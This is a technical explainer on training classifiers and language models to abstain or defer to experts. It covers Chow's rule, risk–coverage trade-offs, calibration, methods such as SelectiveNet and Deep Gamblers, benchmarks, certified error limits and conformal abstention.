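# Training models to abstain or defer: selective prediction, learning to defer and rewards for saying "I don't know"

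## What abstaining and deferring are, and when an answer is worth giving

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or patient records into categories, returns a category for every input, even when it does little better than guessing. A selective classifier answers for some inputs and returns nothing for the others. Ideally, it abstains on the inputs it would most often get wrong, so it gives fewer answers but a smaller share of them are wrong. Older papers call this classification with a reject option. A language model can likewise answer a question or write "I don't know".

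A model abstains when it gives no answer, with no assumption about what happens to the case next. It defers when it passes the case to a specific expert, either a person or another machine, who then decides and can also be wrong. Much of the literature uses "reject" for both, which obscures the need to account for the expert's errors when calculating whether to defer.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a model might do badly on a particular input. The input may be ambiguous, because the categories overlap and the available information doesn't settle which is right. Or it may be novel, because nothing like it appeared in the training data. The paper's example of novelty is a program that scores the stages of sleep. Its developers trained it only on adults, and its accuracy was 77.7% on adults and 66.8% on children. A filter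 for unusual patients then withheld most of the predictions for children. A model's own probability estimates are more reliable for ambiguous inputs than for novel ones, because the model has no data from which to learn how often it errs on inputs unlike any it has seen.

Two numbers describe how a selective model performs. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers itself. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80 cases out of 100 and gets 8 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10% (8 out of 80). Either number is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse. For example, a model that answers only its single safest case will probably have a selective risk of zero, but its coverage will be very low.

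### A price, a limit or an expert

The oldest way to set up the problem is to assign a weight in advance to each consequence of a decision, then look for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, did this for machines reading printed characters that poor printing or equipment noise had spoiled. A 1970 paper by Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections, and later authors usually cite it for what is known as Chow's rule.

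One can also leave prices out and set a limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, made the trade-off between risk and coverage itself the object of study: which combinations of the two can a learning method reach, given a finite sample of data? A designer who knows this can fix one of the two and get the best available value of the other. Their example is a system that takes an error limit of, say, 2% and produces a classifier that stays within it while answering as many cases as possible. Fixing the coverage and minimising the risk works the same way. (Chow's 1957 abstract already offers the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate as an alternative criterion, so the price and the limit are about the same age.)

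Neither version accounts for who handles the cases the model leaves. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) does, by studying a two-stage system in which a model either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor, whom the designer cannot retrain. The decision-maker may have information the model lacks, but may also be inconsistent or biased. Training minimises the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on.

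Madras and colleagues prove that this objective reduces to the one with a fixed penalty for each rejection if the expert's loss is the same on every case. Using a fixed penalty therefore means assuming that the expert is equally fallible throughout, but real experts do better on some cases than others. Suppose a model that screens for melanoma does badly on non-pigmented cases and so passes them to a doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should have answered even though it was uncertain. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. A rule for deferring therefore has to compare the model with the expert on each case, while a rule for abstaining needs only the model's chance of being right.

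### Where the probability comes from

A neural network classifier computes one raw score for each category. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network answers with the top category, and that category's softmax output, here 67%, is the usual measure of its confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that people often treat softmax outputs as probabilities because they have the right form, but that some researchers object to this.

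A language model writes free text, so there is no short list of categories to score, but developers can grade whole answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader (often a program that compares them with a reference answer) scores each one. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. If "I don't know" also gets a score, the scores the developer chooses determine when training favors it over an attempt to answer.

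### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Call λ the error penalty. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. So answering is the better choice when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

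This is Chow's rule, and the right-hand side is the confidence threshold. An error penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With only two categories, the likelier one has a probability of at least one half, so a penalty of 1 or less never justifies abstaining.

The same rule appears in the literature under several scoring schemes. Each can be turned into the next by multiplying all three scores by a positive number or adding the same number to each, and neither step changes which choice is best. Dividing the scores 1, 0 and −λ by 1 + λ, and writing τ for λ/(1 + λ), gives 1 − τ, 0 and −τ. Answering then earns p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ on average, so the threshold is τ. Adding τ to every score gives 1 for a correct answer, τ for an abstention and 0 for a mistake.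 Chow's own version uses costs, with 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and d for a rejection.

| Scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Threshold in the scores | 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | τ |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | τ | 0 | τ |
| Costs | 0 | d | 1 | 1 − d |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the second scheme to train and test language models on short factual questions. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives open language models several of the schemes as written instructions, with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 corresponding to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%. It also corrects an earlier prompt that paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points, which gives a threshold of 67%. A model that followed the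 points would have answered when its confidence was between 67% and 75%, below the stated threshold.

For any three scores, the threshold is the gap between abstaining and being wrong, divided by the gap between being right and being wrong. This formula is useful when the value of abstaining varies. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which studies programs that turn clinical questions into database queries, awards a full point for abstaining when the database cannot answer the question. The paper derives its threshold of λ/(1 + λ) using the score for abstaining on an answerable question, which is 0. If one question in five were unanswerable, abstaining would be worth 0.2 points on average, and at λ = 3 the threshold would rise from 75% to 80%.

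The derivation also takes p as given, so its result is only as accurate as the estimate of p. The clinical system therefore corrects its probability estimates before applying the threshold. Telling a model the scores does not give it an accurate p, and may not even change its decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave language models the +1, 0 and −λ scheme and compared their decisions with those implied by their stated confidence. The models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty was far larger than the possible gain.

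Reinforcement learning can build the rule into the model's behaviour instead. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a scheme equivalent to λ = 1 and estimates p from the model's own attempts at a question. If 3 of 8 attempts are correct, an attempt earns (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25 on average, while abstaining earns 0, so training favours abstention. If 5 are correct, the average is +0.25 and training favours answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves, for a simplified learner with one adjustable number per question, that such training converges to Chow's rule as the pull towards the starting model weakens. Developers usually keep some of this pull so that the model does not drift too far, and as a result the model can still choose wrongly between answering and abstaining on questions close to the threshold.

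### A worked example with 1,000 cases

A model whose stated probabilities are accurate might give its answers a 95% chance of being right on 500 cases, 70% on 300 and 40% on 200. If it answers all 1,000, it will make 25 errors in the first group, 90 in the second and 120 in the third, for a total of 235 errors and 765 correct answers.

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%. The model abstains on the 200 hardest cases and answers the other 800, making 115 errors, for a selective risk of 14.4%. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the model answers only the 500 easiest cases, with a selective risk of 5%. Each score below is the number of correct answers minus the penalty times the number of errors.

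| Cases answered | Correct | Errors | Selective risk | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 765 | 235 | 23.5% | 530 | 60 |
| 800 | 685 | 115 | 14.4% | **570** | 340 |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5.0% | 450 | **400** |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, each of the 200 answers in the 40% group loses 0.2 points on average, so leaving that group out gains 40 points. Leaving out the 70% group as well would lose 120 points. At λ = 3, an answer in the 70% group loses 0.2 points on average, so leaving that group out now gains 60 points. The scheme with the threshold in the scores ranks the options in the same order. At τ = 0.75, the totals for answering 1,000, 800 and 500 cases are 15, 85 and 100, a quarter of the scores in the last column.

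Going from 1,000 answers to 800 avoids 120 errors and gives up 80 correct answers, or 0.67 correct answers for each error avoided. Going from 800 to 500 avoids 90 more errors and gives up 210 more correct answers, or 2.33 for each error avoided. Abstaining on the last 500 as well would give up 19 correct answers for each error avoided. The error penalty is the number of correct answers one is willing to give up to prevent one error, so each step is worthwhile when the penalty exceeds that step's ratio. Anyone whose penalty lies between 0.67 and 2.33 should therefore answer the same 800 cases.

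### Calibration and ranking

The model in the example is well calibrated and ranks its answers well, two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value of t, a share t of the cases to which it gives confidence t are correct. Ranking is how well the confidence scores place correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

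A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model had stated 76.5% confidence on all 1,000 cases. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 765 of the answers are correct, but its confidence would be useless for selecting which cases to answer. At λ = 3, every case would clear the 75% threshold, so the model would answer them all and score 60, compared with 400 for the original model.

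Conversely, squaring the original model's confidence scores, so that 95%, 70% and 40% become 90%, 49% and 16%, makes the model underconfident but keeps the cases in the same order. Any strictly increasing function f preserves this order, so the cases with scores above a cut-off c are exactly those with rescaled scores above f(c). Changing the cut-off from c to f(c) therefore gives the same set of answers, with the same coverage and selective risk.

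Whether the loss of calibration matters depends on how one sets the cut-off. If the model answers its most confident 80% of cases, it answers the same 800 as before. Under Chow's rule at λ = 1, the cut-off is 50%, so the model abstains on the whole middle group, whose squared scores are 49%, and its total score is 450 instead of 570. Chow's rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities. Meeting a limit on coverage takes only a good ranking, while meeting a limit on risk also takes some labelled cases on which to find the cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this point to defend softmax outputs, which may rank cases well even where they are inaccurate as probabilities.

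Repairing calibration after training therefore often does little for selection. The most common repair, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number before the softmax. This cannot change how cases rank by confidence when there are two categories, but it can when there are three or more, because the new top probability also depends on how the rest is divided. Take one case with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% and another with 48%, 26% and 26%. Dividing the raw scores by one half raises the top probability of the first case to 51% and that of the second to 63%, so the second now ranks higher. In practice such swaps matter little. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions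 of five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, helped much more. Some repairs can make selection worse. Sorting confidence scores into a few bins, for example, gives many cases the same score, so the choice among them becomes random.

### Choosing between a price and a limit

Setting a price on abstaining works well when the costs of errors and abstentions can be measured in the same unit. Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019), in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, take the example of payment fraud, where rejecting a case means that an analyst investigates it. A $50 investigation isn't worthwhile for a $5 transaction, however unsure the model is, but it may be for a $1,000 one. If the alternative is to let the $1,000 transaction through, and an investigation would catch the fraud, investigating is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds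 5%. A fuller calculation would include the cost of blocking an honest customer. A limit on the share of wrong answers can't account for the size of the transaction, because it counts a $5 mistake and a $1,000 mistake equally.

Often, though, nobody can say how large the penalty for abstaining should be relative to the penalty for a mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener report this as the usual criticism of cost models such as Chow's. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, for which someone would have to weigh disengaging against making a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that the two penalties may not even share a unit, and *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) adds that the right value depends heavily on the context.

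Limits are easier to state. A clinic knows how many scans its radiologists can review in a day, which sets the coverage the model must reach. A factory may have promised its customers a maximum rate of defects, which sets the limit on selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener cite T. Pietraszek, who in 2005 recommended limiting abstentions where a human expert with limited time takes the rejected cases, and limiting errors in medicine and quality control.

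The objection is fair, but setting a limit also implies a penalty for errors. Franc and colleagues prove that, when the underlying probabilities are known, setting a penalty, limiting risk and limiting coverage all lead to the same strategy: answer every case whose expected error is below some threshold, abstain on every case above it, and, if many cases sit exactly on it, answer a random share of those. In the 1,000 cases, a 10% limit on selective risk allows the model to answer the 500 easiest and 125 of the 300 in the middle group, chosen at random, with 62.5 expected errors in 625 answers. Answering only some of the middle group is reasonable only if the error penalty is 2.33, where answering and abstaining are worth the same. Whoever chose the 10% limit has in effect chosen that penalty, and can check whether it seems right.

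A risk limit applies to the average error rate, so safe answers can offset risky ones. Under the 10% limit, each of those 125 extra answers has a 30% chance of being wrong. The decision on one case also depends on which other cases come in. If next month's 1,000 cases consist of 800 from the easiest group and 200 from the middle one, answering everything produces 40 + 60 = 100 errors, exactly 10%, so the model may now answer every middle-group case. With a penalty of λ = 3 for each wrong answer, it would abstain on all middle-group cases in both months. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the penalty guarantees that no answer has more than a 1/(1 + λ) chance of being wrong, here 25%. But it only loosely determines the selective risk, which is 5% in the example.

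A rough estimate of the penalty for a mistake may be good enough. If the true penalty is 3 points and the designer assumes 1, the model answers 800 cases and scores 340 instead of 400. If the true penalty is 1 and the designer assumes 3, it scores 450 instead of 570. In this example, too much caution loses more points than too little, but either error loses far fewer than having no option to abstain, which leaves a model 340 points short at λ = 3. El-Yaniv and Wiener don't name one set-up as the right one, since that depends on the application. They recommend working out the whole trade-off between risk and coverage first, so that the designer can apply any penalty or limit afterwards.

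## Building a classifier that can refuse

A developer who wants a classifier to abstain usually has a trained network already. The easiest option is to leave the network unchanged and add a rule for withholding answers. Under this rule, the model answers when an input's confidence score is at least a cut-off θ and abstains otherwise.

### Thresholding a finished network

The simplest score is the highest softmax output, also known as the softmax response. It costs nothing extra, because the network computes it anyway.

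Monte Carlo dropout instead measures how much the network's output varies when parts of the network are switched off. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random set of neurons at each step, so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The developer leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network many times (often a hundred) and records the score of the top category each time. The more these scores vary, the lower the confidence.

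Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the two scores in 2017. The scores performed almost identically on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with only 10 categories. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the softmax response was clearly better. When each method answered 60% of the images, the softmax response got 10% of its answers wrong and dropout got more than 20% wrong. They knew of no rigorous explanation for why such a simple score works so well.

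To reach a coverage of 80%, the developer sets θ so that 20% of a sample of cases score below it. The sample needs no labels, but it must be new to the network, which is more confident on data it has trained on. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) reports that a softmax cut-off chosen for 75% coverage on the training images gave only 64% coverage on new images. With n fresh cases, the true coverage is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.9 for 5,000.

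### Training the rejector with the classifier

A classifier's own confidence can be a poor guide to where it fails, especially if the classifier is simple. Suppose it reads one measurement between 0 and 10 and can only use a single threshold, predicting category A below 5 and category B above. The cases are spread evenly and follow this rule, except that between 8 and 9 a faulty instrument makes both labels equally likely. The classifier is then wrong on 5% of all cases, all of them between 8 and 9. If its confidence is the distance from 5, it can only abstain on that whole range by also abstaining on every case closer to 5, which means abstaining on everything from 1 to 9, or 80% of the cases. A separate rejector that can select an interval removes the same errors by abstaining on 10%.

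Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, therefore train two functions together, a classifier h and a rejector r, and allow them to be of different types. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of h(x) is the answer, and the model abstains when r(x) ≤ 0. The loss on one case is

1[y·h(x) ≤ 0] · 1[r(x) > 0] + d · 1[r(x) ≤ 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The costs are those of Chow's own version, with d for an abstention.

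This loss jumps from one value to another, so training has no slope to follow. Cortes and colleagues replace it with a surrogate loss, an easier function that is never below the true one. One such function is

max(0, 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), d(1 − β·r(x))),

where β is a positive constant. If the model gives a wrong answer, r(x) is positive and y·h(x) is not, so the middle term is above 1. If it abstains, the last term is at least d. Pushing the surrogate down therefore limits the true loss as well. In their experiments with kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, this gave a notable improvement over the best existing method based on confidence.

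A more flexible classifier has less to gain. It could learn that labels between 8 and 9 are a coin toss, and its top probability would then identify those cases. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) proves a similar result for models that predict a number. Training the predictor without accounting for rejection falls short only if the model family is too limited to represent the right prediction.

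**SelectiveNet** applies joint training to deep networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv motivate it with an exam in which students choose five questions out of ten: a student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. The network's shared layers feed three outputs, or heads. Head f predicts the category, head g gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to answer, and head h predicts the category a second time. Write ℓ for the ordinary classification loss, c for the target coverage and φ for the average of g over the n training cases. Training minimises

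α · [ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)·g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ) + w · max(0, c − φ)² ] + (1 − α) · (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The first term is the average loss on the cases answered, with a case at g = 0.1 counting a tenth as much as a case at g = 1. On its own, it would push g towards zero on all but the easiest cases, so the second term penalises coverage below the target. The paper sets w to 32 and α to 0.5. With a target of 80%, a coverage of 70% adds 0.16 to the loss, and a coverage of 79% adds 0.0016. The last term trains h to classify every case. Without it, the shared layers would concentrate on part of the training set, which might be the wrong part, before they had learned useful features. The developer discards h after training.

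SelectiveNet must be retrained for each target coverage, and the penalty doesn't make the coverage exact. A network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of new images, so SelectiveNet also needs a cut-off chosen using fresh cases.

**Deep Gamblers**, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), makes abstention an extra category. The name comes from a comparison with betting on a race between m horses. A gambler divides a sum of money among the horses and may hold some back. A bet on the winner pays o times the stake, and money held back keeps its value. In the network, the softmax outputs p₁ to pₘ are the bets on the m categories, and an additional output pₘ₊₁ is the reserve. If y is the true category, training maximises the average of

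log(o · p_y + pₘ₊₁).

The payoff o must lie between 1 and m, because below 1 betting never beats holding the money back, and above m spreading the money evenly over all the horses always does. After training, the developer ranks cases by the amount held in reserve and can reach any coverage with the same network.

If the top category has probability p and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others, the best reserve is o(1 − p)/(o − 1), or the whole sum if p is below 1/o. With o = 2.2, the three groups in the earlier 1,000-case example, whose probabilities were 95%, 70% and 40%, would have reserves of 9%, 55% and 100%. Since the reserve falls as p rises, ranking such cases by reserve gives much the same order as ranking them by top probability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can work out the best reserve from the probabilities without training it. They attribute their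 results to the loss, which they think makes the network learn a better internal representation of the images.

Training with this method can be awkward. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything unless they used the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) notes that the payoff stays fixed throughout training, so nothing explicitly steers abstention towards harder examples. It describes self-adaptive training, a 2020 method that tries to fix this by mixing the network's own predictions into the training labels. If the label is "cat" but the network keeps predicting "dog", the weight on "cat" might fall from 1 to 0.6, and the loss then gives the remaining 0.4 to the abstain output.

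### How much the trained rejectors gained

The early image results favoured the new methods. These are the selective risks on CIFAR-10 that Geifman and El-Yaniv and Liu and colleagues reported in 2019:

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
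| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the ordinary network makes 679 errors if it answers them all. Abstaining on the 1,000 images with the lowest softmax response leaves 260 errors. At the same coverage, SelectiveNet leaves 219 and Deep Gamblers leaves 197, so most of the benefit comes from having any threshold at all.

Deep Gamblers makes 63 fewer errors than the ordinary network at 90% coverage, but it already made 67 fewer before abstaining on anything. At 95% coverage it makes 101 fewer, so the abstention score seems to have helped there as well. At 70% it no longer makes fewer errors. The same check isn't possible for SelectiveNet, because its table gives a single full-coverage figure for all methods.

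In 2023, Feng and colleagues took the networks that these methods had trained, but ignored the purpose-built abstention scores and ranked the cases by softmax response instead. This selected cases better than the purpose-built scores did at every coverage level and on every dataset they tried. Much of the earlier gain had therefore come from training a better classifier rather than from the abstention scores.

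Pugnana and colleagues then ran the widest comparison, testing 18 methods on 44 datasets, 24 tabular and 20 image. They calculated each method's relative error by dividing its selective risk by the risk of always guessing the most common category, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. The best method was an ensemble, which averages the softmax responses of several separately trained networks. On tasks with more than two categories, its relative error fell from 0.182 at 99% coverage to 0.117 at 70%. A single ordinary network with a softmax threshold came second, falling from 0.197 to 0.127. One method that trains a separate model to predict the classifier's loss stayed at 0.256 even when it abstained on 30% of cases. On two-category tasks, Deep Gamblers was one of the two worst methods.

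These rankings are only weak evidence of which method is best, because between 8 and 14 of the methods were statistically indistinguishable from the top one at each coverage level. Still, the comparison gives a developer little reason to start with a specially trained rejector, and an ensemble is the safer choice if there is enough computing power.

The benchmark also showed that, on seven two-category datasets where one category was rare, most methods abstained disproportionately on the rare one. At 70% coverage, the rare category's share of the cases SelectiveNet answered was 0.375 times its share of the data. If 20% of patients had a disease, they would make up 7.5% of the patients the model answered for. For 11 of the 18 methods, the share fell by more than half. Only two methods avoided the problem, and both set their cut-offs to preserve the model's ability to tell the rare category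 from the common one.

### Better scores for the same network

If the classifier matters more than the rejector, a developer can still look for a better score to take from it. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Among all rules that reject a given share of the correct answers, the lemma says that the one that lets through the fewest wrong ones ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio

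p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among the cases the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) is how common they are among those it gets wrong. Multiplying this ratio by the overall odds of a correct answer gives the odds of being right on x. The ideal ranking is therefore the same as under Chow's rule. The new part is that one can estimate the ratio without trusting the softmax outputs.

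One of their scores does this by using the network's internal representation to measure how far a new input is from the nearest training examples that the classifier got right and the nearest that it got wrong (25 to 50 of each works well). The score is higher when the correctly classified examples are closer relative to the misclassified ones. Heng and Soh then add this score to a much simpler one, the margin between the network's two highest raw outputs before the softmax.

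The paper summarises each method by its selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Its image models are CLIP, which matches pictures to written descriptions, and EVA, a more conventional classifier. The altered versions of ImageNet include sketches and corrupted photographs.

| Score | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ImageNet and six altered versions | EVA, ImageNet | Text model, Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
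| Softmax response | 9.1% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| Margin | 4.8% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| Margin and distances | 4.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 12.0% |

On images, most of the improvement comes from the margin, which takes as little computation as the softmax response. Adding the distances improves CLIP's results further but barely helps EVA, and the choice of score makes little difference on the reviews. The distance score also needs labelled examples, but a small number is enough. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, the combined score averages 4.6%, still better than the margin alone. On average, the combined score is the best of Heng and Soh's scores for CLIP, but variants that measure distances to category averages do slightly better for EVA and the reviews. Changing the classifier made a larger difference than adding the distances. On the four image sets used to test both models, the combined score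 averages 6.4% with CLIP and 4.0% with EVA, the more accurate model.

### The gap to an ideal selector

Rabanser and Papernot ask how far each of these scores is from the best possible score. Their ideal selector answers every case the classifier gets right before any it gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy on all cases is a, this selector makes no errors up to a coverage of a, and at any higher coverage c its accuracy on the cases it answers is a/c.

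The model in the 1,000-case example is right 76.5% of the time. At 80% coverage, its accuracy is 85.6%, while the ideal selector's would be 0.765/0.8 = 95.6%. This gap of 10 percentage points exists even though the model's probabilities are accurate. If nothing in the inputs reveals which answers are wrong, no score can close the gap, because the ideal selector uses information available only after the outcome is known.

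Rabanser and Papernot therefore bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc.

The first is noise of this kind, which no model can remove. The second is the classifier's limits, the third is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong cases, the fourth is chance variation in a finite sample, and the last is imperfect training and changes in the data. In the experiments, larger networks had smaller gaps, and images that human annotators labeled differently had larger ones.

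The terms overlap, so the sum doesn't show exactly how much each fix would gain. But the developer can test the ranking term by training a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are correct. If the second model does this better than the classifier's own confidence, a better ranking is available. If it doesn't, more work on the score is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to improve the classifier or the labels.

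### Certifying a threshold

A cut-off that gave a 1% error rate on held-out cases may have done so by luck. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure that turns the held-out result into an upper limit on the true selective risk. It works with any confidence score, though with a bad one the model must abstain more often to stay within the limit.

Suppose the model answers n held-out cases at some fixed cut-off and gets k of them wrong. If its true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be the binomial sum

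Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The larger b is, the smaller this chance. The upper limit is the value of b at which it equals δ, the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong.

With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ, so the limit is b = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 300 answered cases and δ = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%, so even a perfect record on 300 cases certifies only that the error rate is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%. Certifying a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake.

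The developer also has to find the cut-off, and trying many of them gives luck more chances. The procedure limits this by testing only a few:

1. Sort the m held-out cases by confidence and place the cut-off in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above it and compute the limit b, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
3. If b is below the target, lower the cut-off to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it.
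4. Repeat, halving the range each time, for ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds.

Each round has less than a δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ chance of giving a limit that is too low, so the chance that any of them does is below δ. With 1,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, there are ten rounds, and each uses 0.005. If the classifier answers 300 cases without an error, the certified limit on its error rate is then 1.75%, compared with 0.99% for a single round at 0.05.

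Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. With a target error of 1% on CIFAR-10, the network answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Coverage was much lower on harder tasks. With a 2% target, it was 21% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on ImageNet. It rose to 59% on ImageNet when an answer counted as correct if the true category was among the network's top five. The error on separate test images stayed below the target every time.

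However, the limits printed in the paper are lower than those its formula gives. In the 1% case, the network answered about 3,911 of 5,000 held-out images and made about 31 errors. The paper lists a limit of 0.99%, but solving the binomial equation at δ = 0.001 gives 1.3%, or 1.5% once δ is divided among the 13 rounds. The method is sound, but the printed limits are not guaranteed at the stated confidence. Any such guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

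Pugnana and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 of their methods. Their strictest target was an error rate one-tenth of that from always guessing the most common category. The method with the highest coverage, a softmax threshold set by cross-validation, answered 56% of cases on average, about 40 percentage points more than the worst method.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods provide guarantees by assuming only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Applied to abstention, they can limit the chance that a new case receives a wrong answer. This chance equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those on which the model abstains.

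To keep this chance at or below 5% with 999 labelled cases, the developer sets the lowest cut-off that leaves at most 49 wrong answers above it. Suppose a new case brings the total to 1,000. If the model answers it wrongly, it must be among the 50 most confident errors in the whole set. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new case has at most a 50 in 1,000 chance of being one of those errors. In general, with n labelled cases and a limit of q, the number of wrong answers above the cut-off must be at most q(n + 1) − 1.

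In the 1,000-case example, this limit lets the model answer all 500 of the easiest cases, with 25 errors, and about 80 from the middle group, with 24 more. About 4.9% of all cases then receive a wrong answer, but 49 wrong answers out of 580 is a selective risk of 8.4%. The difference grows as coverage falls, and a model that answers only 5% of cases meets the 5% limit even if all its answers are wrong.

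The binomial certificate holds with probability 1 − δ for the cut-off the developer chooses, whereas the conformal limit holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a cut-off that exceeds the conformal limit. This weaker guarantee needs less data. For a 1% limit, 99 labelled cases with no wrong answers above the cut-off are enough, while the binomial certificate needs 299 answered cases at 95% confidence, even for a cut-off fixed in advance.

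The conformal limit suits a hospital that wants to cap the share of all its patients who receive a wrong automatic diagnosis. For a patient who has just received a diagnosis from the model, a limit on selective risk is more useful because it covers only the cases the model answered, and the cases on which it abstained are not evidence of whether this diagnosis is right.

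## Training a model to hand cases to an expert

When an expert decides the cases that a model leaves, the errors of both count. Write h(x) for the model's answer to case x, m for the expert's answer and y for the correct one. The rejector's decision is r(x), which is 1 if it defers and 0 if the model answers. The system loss is the average over all cases of

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1].

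The loss on each case is 1 if the final decision, made by either the model or the expert, is wrong, and 0 otherwise. System accuracy, the accuracy of the model and expert together, is one minus the average loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimises it. Take a single case x. If the model answers with category k, it errs with probability 1 − P(y = k | x), so its best answer is the likeliest category. If it defers, the system errs with probability 1 − P(m = y | x). The choice on one case doesn't affect any other, so the lowest loss comes from picking the smaller error probability every time. The model should defer when

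P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x).

This is Chow's rule with the fixed threshold replaced by the expert's chance of being right on this case. The rule depends only on how often the expert is right on cases where the model's input is x, so the model doesn't need any extra information the expert has, such as what a patient said during the examination.

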